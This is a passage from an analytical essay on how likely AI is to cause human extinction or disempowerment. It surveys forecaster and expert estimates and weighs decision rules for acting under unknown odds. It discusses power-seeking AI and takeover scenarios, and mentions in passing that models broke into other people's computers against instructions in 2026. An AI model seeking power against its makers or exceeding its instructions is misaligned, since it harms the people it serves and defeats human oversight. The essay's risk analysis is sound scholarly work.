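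2. People have strong incentives to build it (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems seek power in this way and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
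6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

This method makes it easier to see where people disagree, since someone who expects alignment to be easy can lower the third figure and leave the others alone. But small changes to the figures can change the result a lot. The product would fall to 1.6 per cent if every figure were 10 points lower, and rise to nearly 13 per cent if every figure were 10 points higher (with the last capped at 100).

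The first two figures now look too low, because several companies are spending enormous sums trying to build such systems. Raising them to 95 and 100 per cent, and leaving the other four unchanged, brings the total to about 9 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to over 10 per cent.

Splitting a claim into steps can push an estimate down. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of each of six steps but says 80 because 95 sounds overconfident. The product falls from 74 per cent to 26, although no single answer looks unreasonable. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Each step also assumes the earlier ones, which is hard to keep in mind. The fifth claim is about a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and alignment has proved difficult. Anyone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low an estimate, though damage on that scale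 would also alarm governments.

The same trick can make disaster look likely. Suppose that, for things to go well, developers must align their AI, their rivals must do the same, nobody must use obedient AI to seize power, and people must keep their influence afterwards. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all four happen is 41 per cent, which leaves a 59 per cent chance of disaster. A person could find both lists reasonable without noticing that they conflict.

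Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate also leaves out every route to catastrophe that doesn't pass through his six steps, such as a coup by people with obedient AI, gradual disempowerment, or a plague that terrorists design with AI's help. The actual risk from all routes combined must therefore be higher than the actual risk from the one he estimates.

### What the surveys asked

The best current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years.

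The panel gave separate answers for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Each set assumes that its scenario happens, so an overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. A forecaster who gave these answers for 2100 and thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the total risk at 6 per cent.

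The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 per cent.

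In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in its survey. It asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

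AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024. Its 2025 *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon".

The highest median comes from specialists. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ran from 5 to 95 per cent.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Deadline | Median |
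|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.4% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Existential-risk specialists | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |

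These figures can't be compared directly because the questions covered different outcomes. Only the panel's question covered a disaster in which AI killed a billion people and the rest recovered. Only the researchers' and specialists' questions covered AI taking power permanently without killing anyone. The specialists' question did not mention AI, so it could also include a nuclear war that ended civilisation for good. One specialist put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

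News reports often ignore such differences. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts itself says it doesn't know how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction, and suspects the share is low.

### Insiders' figures from 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and others in the industry responded with their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company's researchers really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) adds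 that Hubinger considers current risks low and that the figure applies to a future without proper safeguards. Hubinger's post does not include the condition about safeguards, but he does say in it that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he does not predict that the deaths will happen by then. He claims no precision for the 50 per cent figure, which reflects several unresolved basic disputes about AI.

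Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has given the most immediate warning. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). He also thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover about 50 percent likely, but he gave no date for that.

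Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's 10 per cent comes to about 1 per cent a year, a twentieth of Christiano's figure. But Hubinger's figure covers only the death of everyone, while Christiano's includes much milder outcomes. Greenblatt guesses that a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction. If Greenblatt and Hubinger are both right, and takeover is the main route to extinction, the chance of a takeover is over 40 per cent. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt one of the two numbers.

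Other well-known people have given estimates without much explanation. Axios lists Musk at about 20 per cent and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. LeCun thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. In a post also reproduced by Zeteo, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but found the pace of progress terrifying.

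Insiders may have seen systems that the public has not, so their alarm is some evidence of risk. But they don't publish the calculations behind their estimates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the alarm comes from unreleased models and how much from arguments anyone can read.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

People who expect a disaster are more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it, so a survey of specialists in existential risk will find high estimates even if the arguments are weak. In an online discussion of the February results, one reader complained that the organisers had invited many people partly because they already shared a set of ideas. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard is an even clearer case, because people who attend such an event are not typical of others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports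 that, before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent to a question adapted from the one AI Impacts had used.

AI Impacts took more trouble to avoid this. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and it paid people to take part. About 15 per cent of those it contacted responded. The median estimate among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines was also 5 per cent, so campaigners did not produce the result. But this also means that many of the 5 per cent estimates came from people who had hardly considered the subject, and whose skill at building AI may not extend to predicting its effects on the world.

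The wording of a question also changes the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of its question. The general version, quoted above, had a median of 5 per cent. Another version asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10 per cent. These answers are inconsistent, because the general version includes those catastrophes and so can't have a lower probability. Part of the explanation may be that people prefer round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can change an answer from 5 to 10 per cent.

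The effect was much larger when researchers first showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million, which would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts points out that only one experiment has found this, and doubts that a person who means one in a million would write 5 per cent instead of 0 or 1. The lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, because the examples could have made people guess too low.

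Even "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning. In a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, reported by Axios, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 1 per cent for catastrophe by 2030 under its own definition, even with rapid progress. The first group either had far smaller disasters in mind or was far more pessimistic.

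The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. It concludes that for most of them it was not extinction. This is compatible with the 5 per cent median, because a researcher may think extinction has a 1 in 20 chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Support for caution does not reveal a probability either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of them may have thought extinction very unlikely but still too likely to accept.

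### No past cases, and a habit of underestimating AI

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses, but there are no such records for superintelligence. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, which suggests that natural threats rarely destroy a species as widespread as ours. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. We can't use that record to estimate the risk from advanced AI, because it didn't exist in any of those centuries.

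Forecasters' estimates depend largely on what they compare AI with. Thousands of new technologies have appeared without killing everyone, which suggests a tiny risk, but the arrival of a more capable species has often gone badly for its less capable relatives, which suggests a large one. Neither comparison is obviously right.

Forecasts of extinction are also nearly impossible to score. Christiano's has an unusually early deadline, but even a year without disaster would reveal little about its accuracy. If one person puts the chance of disaster that year at 20 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, they put the chance of no disaster at 80 and 99.9 per cent. That outcome would therefore favour the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1.

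Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked, and in recent years they have mostly been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

In 2026, AI again progressed faster than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began on 20 April. Participants predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR announced that an early version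 of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Forecasts have also changed quickly. According to AI Impacts, researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question, between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, which were fourteen months apart.

Some people have overestimated progress. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and Musk expected AGI by 2026. The underestimates came mostly from large panels of careful forecasters, whose medians appear in the table above.

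This record is a reason to give more weight to the panel's rapid scenario, and so to its estimate of 10 per cent rather than 2. It does not show that 10 per cent is too low, because people can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about what powerful AI would do. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and their concern about extinction.

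Estimates also go out of date quickly. The panel's survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face and several months before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of people working in national security. Of those surveyed, 61 per cent put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that the loss-of-control incidents came after it closed and would surely have affected the answers.

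### Why months of argument changed so little

The 2022 tournament was meant to bring the experts and superforecasters closer together through months of debate, with cash prizes for persuasive arguments. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Superforecasters could suspect that the experts had entered the field because they were already worried, and experts could suspect that the superforecasters knew little about AI. They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Those who saw extinction as an extraordinary claim wanted more than a chain of plausible arguments before calling it likely, while those who thought it extraordinary to build something cleverer than people put the burden on whoever said it would be safe. No event during the tournament could show who was right about 2100.

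In *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which people disagree about AI. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many leading researchers and executives have appeared. They then broke each argument into premises and sorted these into five types: facts ("no large program has ever stayed free of bugs"), forecasts ("AI will improve gradually"), claims about causes ("good AI systems will block attacks by bad ones"), definitions, and values.

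They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They counted a disagreement as a "root" if it did not depend on another. On average, 40 per cent of the roots in a pair were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about facts and 11 per cent about values. Facts made up 39 per cent of the premises, so people disagreed about them much less than their frequency would suggest.

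The study illustrates this by comparing LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and he argues that we would get no second chance after an existential disaster. Most of their other disagreements follow from these differences.

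The method is limited because podcast guests are not a random sample, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so the language models had to infer them, and a mistaken inference could hide a real moral conflict. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months. Those experts also reached little agreement, and that project likewise traced the dispute to causes and forecasts rather than morals.

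In principle this is encouraging, because evidence can settle a forecast but not a clash of values. Irving thinks the evidence will come too late to change course. That may be true of whether a superintelligence would kill people, but some of the disputed premises can be tested sooner. For example, some panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. The accidents of 2026 have begun to test that prediction.

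## What prudence requires when the odds are unknown

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will kill or disempower humanity, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do about it. People who say the risk deserves attention may be making any of three demands.

- Study the risk. Some people should work out how advanced AI could go wrong and what might prevent it.
- Pay to reduce it. Governments and companies should spend large sums on safeguards, which means spending less on other things.
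- Stop building. Developers should halt work on more capable AI, either for good or until somebody shows how to make it safe.

Studying the risk costs little, so it is justified if the danger is credible and the research might help. Anyone who asks for large sums must also show that the money would reduce the risk enough to justify the expense. Those who want to stop development must show that the danger outweighs the benefits AI would otherwise bring, and that the work would not continue elsewhere.

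### Chalmers's hundred people and Russell's aliens

Chalmers made the most modest demand in 2010, when he wrote that even "a small chance" of a singularity was reason to think about what form it might take and whether people could influence it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott answered that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that the hundred might achieve nothing, but argued that nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of the thinking.

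It is difficult to object to this, because a hundred salaries are a trivial expense for the world.

In a 2014 article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying, "OK, call us when you get here". They thought people were treating AI in more or less this way. In Russell's 2019 version, retold in Henshall's *Time* profile *Stuart Russell*, the aliens send an email and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

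The comparison with a message from aliens makes the danger look more certain than it is, since such a message would prove that they exist and are on their way. A closer match would be a faint signal that some astronomers take for a message and others for static, which would still be worth studying. The aliens are also coming whatever people do, whereas superintelligence will arrive only if somebody builds it. The story is therefore an argument for preparing for superintelligence, but it has no bearing on whether to stop building it. Yet Russell told Henshall that humanity had "returned to the office" when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a pause is a much larger demand than answering a message.

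Other informal versions of the argument don't specify how much caution is needed. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, allows that superintelligence may turn out to be an over-hyped risk but concludes that the stakes call for "thoughtful caution". That could mean anything from a hundred researchers to a worldwide ban.

### Eighty million expected deaths

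The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With just over eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths. This figure is an average, since either everyone dies or no one does. By this reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of losing everybody deserves as much effort to prevent as the certain loss of 80 million people, and lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would be worth as much as saving eight million lives.

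Some people would give the worst outcome even more weight than this. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a decision-maker may reasonably give extra attention to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are precisely known. But neither approach shows how much to spend, because that also depends on what the money would achieve.

### Jones's calculation

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not on what they would accept to give up their lives. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death.

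The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he grants there is little reason to think that was the right amount.

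Jones's figure counts only people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base their policy on the value of future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people living today.

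The amount someone would pay to remove a risk is only an upper limit on what is worth spending, since the money may not remove it. Jones therefore builds a model with three main assumptions. The risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and it arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. He then calculates the best share of output to spend in each of the ten years.

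| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of output per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | nothing |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Because the true values are unknown, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, letting the risk vary between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

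The percentages appear to be far too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' output, or roughly $134,000 a person. In the model this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, far less than it costs. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the equation, which counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. If all ten years count as a cost, the risk has to be ten times as large to justify the same spending. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of output at a risk of 10 per cent, and nothing at 1 per cent. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent.

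A 1 per cent risk may still be worth paying to reduce, because the calculation against it assumes that halving the removable risk would take a whole year's output, which is a guess. Testing models before release or hiring auditors costs a tiny fraction of that. If 1 per cent of a year's output could achieve the same reduction, each person would pay $850 for a reduction in risk worth $25,000. The result depends much more on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured, than on whether a life is valued at $5 million or $10 million.

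A simpler test avoids the model. Suppose a safety programme would cost every American $100, or about $34 billion in total. By the government's usual standard, it is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by 1 in 100,000. To meet that standard, the programme would have to remove a thousandth of the risk of death from AI if that risk is 1 per cent, or a hundredth if it is 0.1 per cent.

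### Deciding without probabilities

All these calculations start from a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks how likely AI is to do horrific harm within fifty years, and sees no basis for preferring 10 per cent to 20, 40 or 60. He borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example that one could get a political scientist to name the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but acting on the answer would be foolish.

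Treating every possibility as equally likely does not help, because the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. Dividing survival into nine kinds of future lowers that chance to 10 per cent.

The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle, which holds that a threat of serious, irreversible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two influential versions. The Rio Declaration, from the United Nations' 1992 environment conference, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, saying that people should take precautions even before science has fully established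 cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

Applied to AI, the Rio wording supports research and affordable safeguards, but it requires measures to be cost-effective, so somebody still has to estimate what they would achieve. The Wingspread wording could support a halt, since no developer can prove that a superintelligence would be safe, but the same wording could also have stopped many technologies that turned out well.

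### When to choose the least bad worst case

A more exact rule for unknown odds is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which you choose between two offers. With the first you will either receive $100 or be shot, and with the second you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second.

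Maximin is much too cautious a rule for general use. Suppose one option leads to a result of 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another leads to 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of them taken from the philosopher John Rawls.

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
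2. The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

AI clearly meets the third condition, since everyone could die. It arguably meets the first, because experts' estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. Whether it meets the fourth is disputed, but the panels of forecasters and the break-ins of 2026 are enough to distinguish the threat from an alien invasion. The second condition is a problem for the case for a halt, because people care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine or poverty. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst case would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

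Sunstein advises asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by eliminating it. Both questions can be answered usefully even when the probabilities are unknown. The worst case for AI, human extinction, is as bad as an outcome can be. People would lose almost nothing by funding research and little by funding a programme that costs $100 a person, so precaution supports both. They might lose a great deal by halting AI development, in which case the probabilities would matter again.

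He also notes that some older applications of maximin have aged badly. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and Elster thought the same of nuclear power. It now looks as if rejecting either technology would have done real harm. These examples are a fair warning to anyone who finds a worst case easy to imagine, though a harmful crop is far easier to withdraw than a superintelligence.

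Complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that a probability lies within some range, and the same decision may be right across that whole range. If the risk from AI is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, a programme that would be worth its cost at 0.1 per cent is also worth it at any higher probability in that range, so nobody needs to settle the argument about p(doom) before paying for it.

### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

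In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers made this mistake even though they were experts working with well-understood physics. They could correct their figures before the next test, but an equally bad mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it.

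People have made most technologies safe by trial and error, and where that is impossible, keeping options open is valuable. Suppose a new technology has a 95 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of doing irreversible damage worth 1,000. The expected value of launching it today is 95 − 50, or 45, which is better than never launching it. But if a year's delay would reduce the benefits to 95 and reveal whether the technology is dangerous, the developers could wait and launch it only if it was safe. The expected value of waiting would be 0.95 × 95, or about 90, twice that of launching today. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when its damage is irreversible.

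The whole gain in this example comes from what people learn during the year. If they learned nothing, the delay would lower the expected value from 45 to about 40. It is unclear how much people would learn from a pause in AI development. Researchers could study existing models more thoroughly without having to keep moving on to new ones. But many of the lessons of 2026 came from watching new and powerful models misbehave, and some dangers may not appear in weaker systems.

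### Deaths that AI might prevent

The precautionary principle can also count against taking precautions. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein complained that the principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Banning a drug may kill the patients it would have cured. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* discusses a related objection from the philosopher Neil Manson, that for all anyone knows, the precautions themselves might lead to catastrophe. A ban on AI might, for example, leave humanity without the means to stop an engineered plague.

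Mere possibilities of this kind exist on both sides and cannot settle much. The deaths that AI might prevent are a more serious matter. About 62 million people die every year. If AI could end all of these deaths, which is the most generous assumption possible, 80 million lives would be the price of a delay of about fifteen months. A longer delay would cause more deaths than a 1 per cent risk of extinction is expected to. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the limit would be nearly 13 years. (This counts deaths equally, whatever the age of the person who dies, and leaves out everyone not yet born.)

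Several economic models reach uncomfortable conclusions this way. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10 per cent annual growth, and found that quite large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even greater one. Bostrom finds still larger risks acceptable on the assumption that only people now alive count.

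But these models often compare only two choices, AI now and no AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an online commentary that extends Jones's model, adds the possibility of a pause to work on safety and of growth from sources other than AI, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Even Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

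This strengthens the case for paying to reduce the risk and doesn't count against studying it, since people who hope AI will cure diseases have good reason to want it to work safely.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics of AI warnings often bring up a well-known weakness of expected value. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates it with a short dialogue in which the philosopher Blaise Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers to repay Pascal tomorrow in extra days of happy life if he hands over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Multiplying that promise by its probability gives an expected gain of 100 days, in exchange for one. Pascal can find no mistake in the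 arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

The mugger could have offset any probability Pascal named, however small, by promising more. A person with an extravagant enough story can therefore get anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by values to do almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself known for warning about superintelligence, named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest that Pascal should consider other possible muggers. Somebody else might reward him just as lavishly for keeping his wallet, and he has no reason to think this less likely. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty also arises for people who don't calculate expected value. Any theory that lets a large enough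 prize make up for any probability, however tiny, is "reckless" and has severe problems. The alternative, "timidity", sometimes means passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which is also hard to defend.

A risk of 1 per cent is far too large to be Pascalian. It is fourteen orders of magnitude larger than Pascal's estimate, and people routinely insure their houses against less likely events. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* doesn't set an exact boundary. It gives one in 10 billion as an example of odds that do seem Pascalian, but says it is a mistake to dismiss a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 as Pascalian. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* likewise argues that people can reason tolerably well about odds of 1 in 10,000, but only confuse themselves with odds of one in a billion.

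The size of the stakes also matters. The mugger can always promise more days, but a disaster can kill at most the eight billion people now alive. At Pascal's odds of one in 10 quadrillion, their extinction amounts to less than a millionth of one expected death, too little to require action. The mugging problem returns only if one adds enormous numbers of future people, which is a good reason to base the case on people alive today, as Jones does.

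The probability of making a difference can still be tiny. A person who gives $50 to a safety charity may change the risk of extinction by less than one in a trillion. The donor is a little like Pascal, but also like a voter in a national election, whose single vote almost never decides the result. A government that spends billions has a much better chance of having an effect.

### Do invented probabilities bring the mugger back?

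Many sceptics complain that the probability is made up, rather than that it is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that "pseudo-quantification" makes speculation respectable, and they compare the risk to alien invasion, which governments don't worry much about.

This is a good objection, because the mugger's trick was to get Pascal to name a number. A modern mugger would describe a catastrophe and ask whether you could be more than 99 per cent sure that he was wrong, rather than ask for odds of one in 10 quadrillion. Most people are uncomfortable claiming such certainty about a subject they don't know well, so they concede 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of everyone is 80 million people. The same question would work for alien invasions and any number of prophecies. If we gave each of a hundred unrelated prophecies of doom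 a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would come true would be about 63 per cent.

A figure of 1 per cent therefore escapes Pascal's mugging only if there is a reason for it besides modesty. An alien invasion offers no such reason, because we know of no invaders. But several companies are openly trying to build superintelligent AI, their models have already broken into other people's computers against instructions, and some of the developers say they do not know how to control a much stronger system. This evidence doesn't depend on how many people would die. It is too imprecise to distinguish 1 per cent from 3, but it makes one in a billion very hard to defend.

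Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not adopt a policy that makes sense if the risk is 5 per cent but not if it is 2 per cent, because no one can tell the two apart. Their objection is much weaker against a policy that makes sense at any risk between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The question for each of the three demands is whether it makes sense across that range.

### The demands at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent

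| Risk that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Share of the risk a $100-a-person programme must remove | Longest delay worth accepting if AI could end all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1/100 | 7 weeks |
| 1% | 80 million | 1/1,000 | 15 months |
| 10% | 800 million | 1/10,000 | 13 years |

The last column assumes that the delay removes the risk completely. Its figures would be ten times as large if AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths.

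Studying the risk is justified at all three probabilities, and would be at a much lower one. Even at 0.1 per cent, the expected deaths are about equal to the population of Switzerland, while Chalmers's hundred people would cost very little.

Spending to reduce the risk is also justified at all three probabilities, but the amounts differ greatly. At 0.1 per cent, a government should fund cheap measures that could realistically remove a hundredth of the risk, but should not spend several per cent of national output. At 1 per cent, it should be willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on programmes that would remove even a small part of the risk, and more if there is evidence that the spending is effective. At 10 per cent, Jones's model with the costs corrected supports spending nearly a sixth of national output every year.

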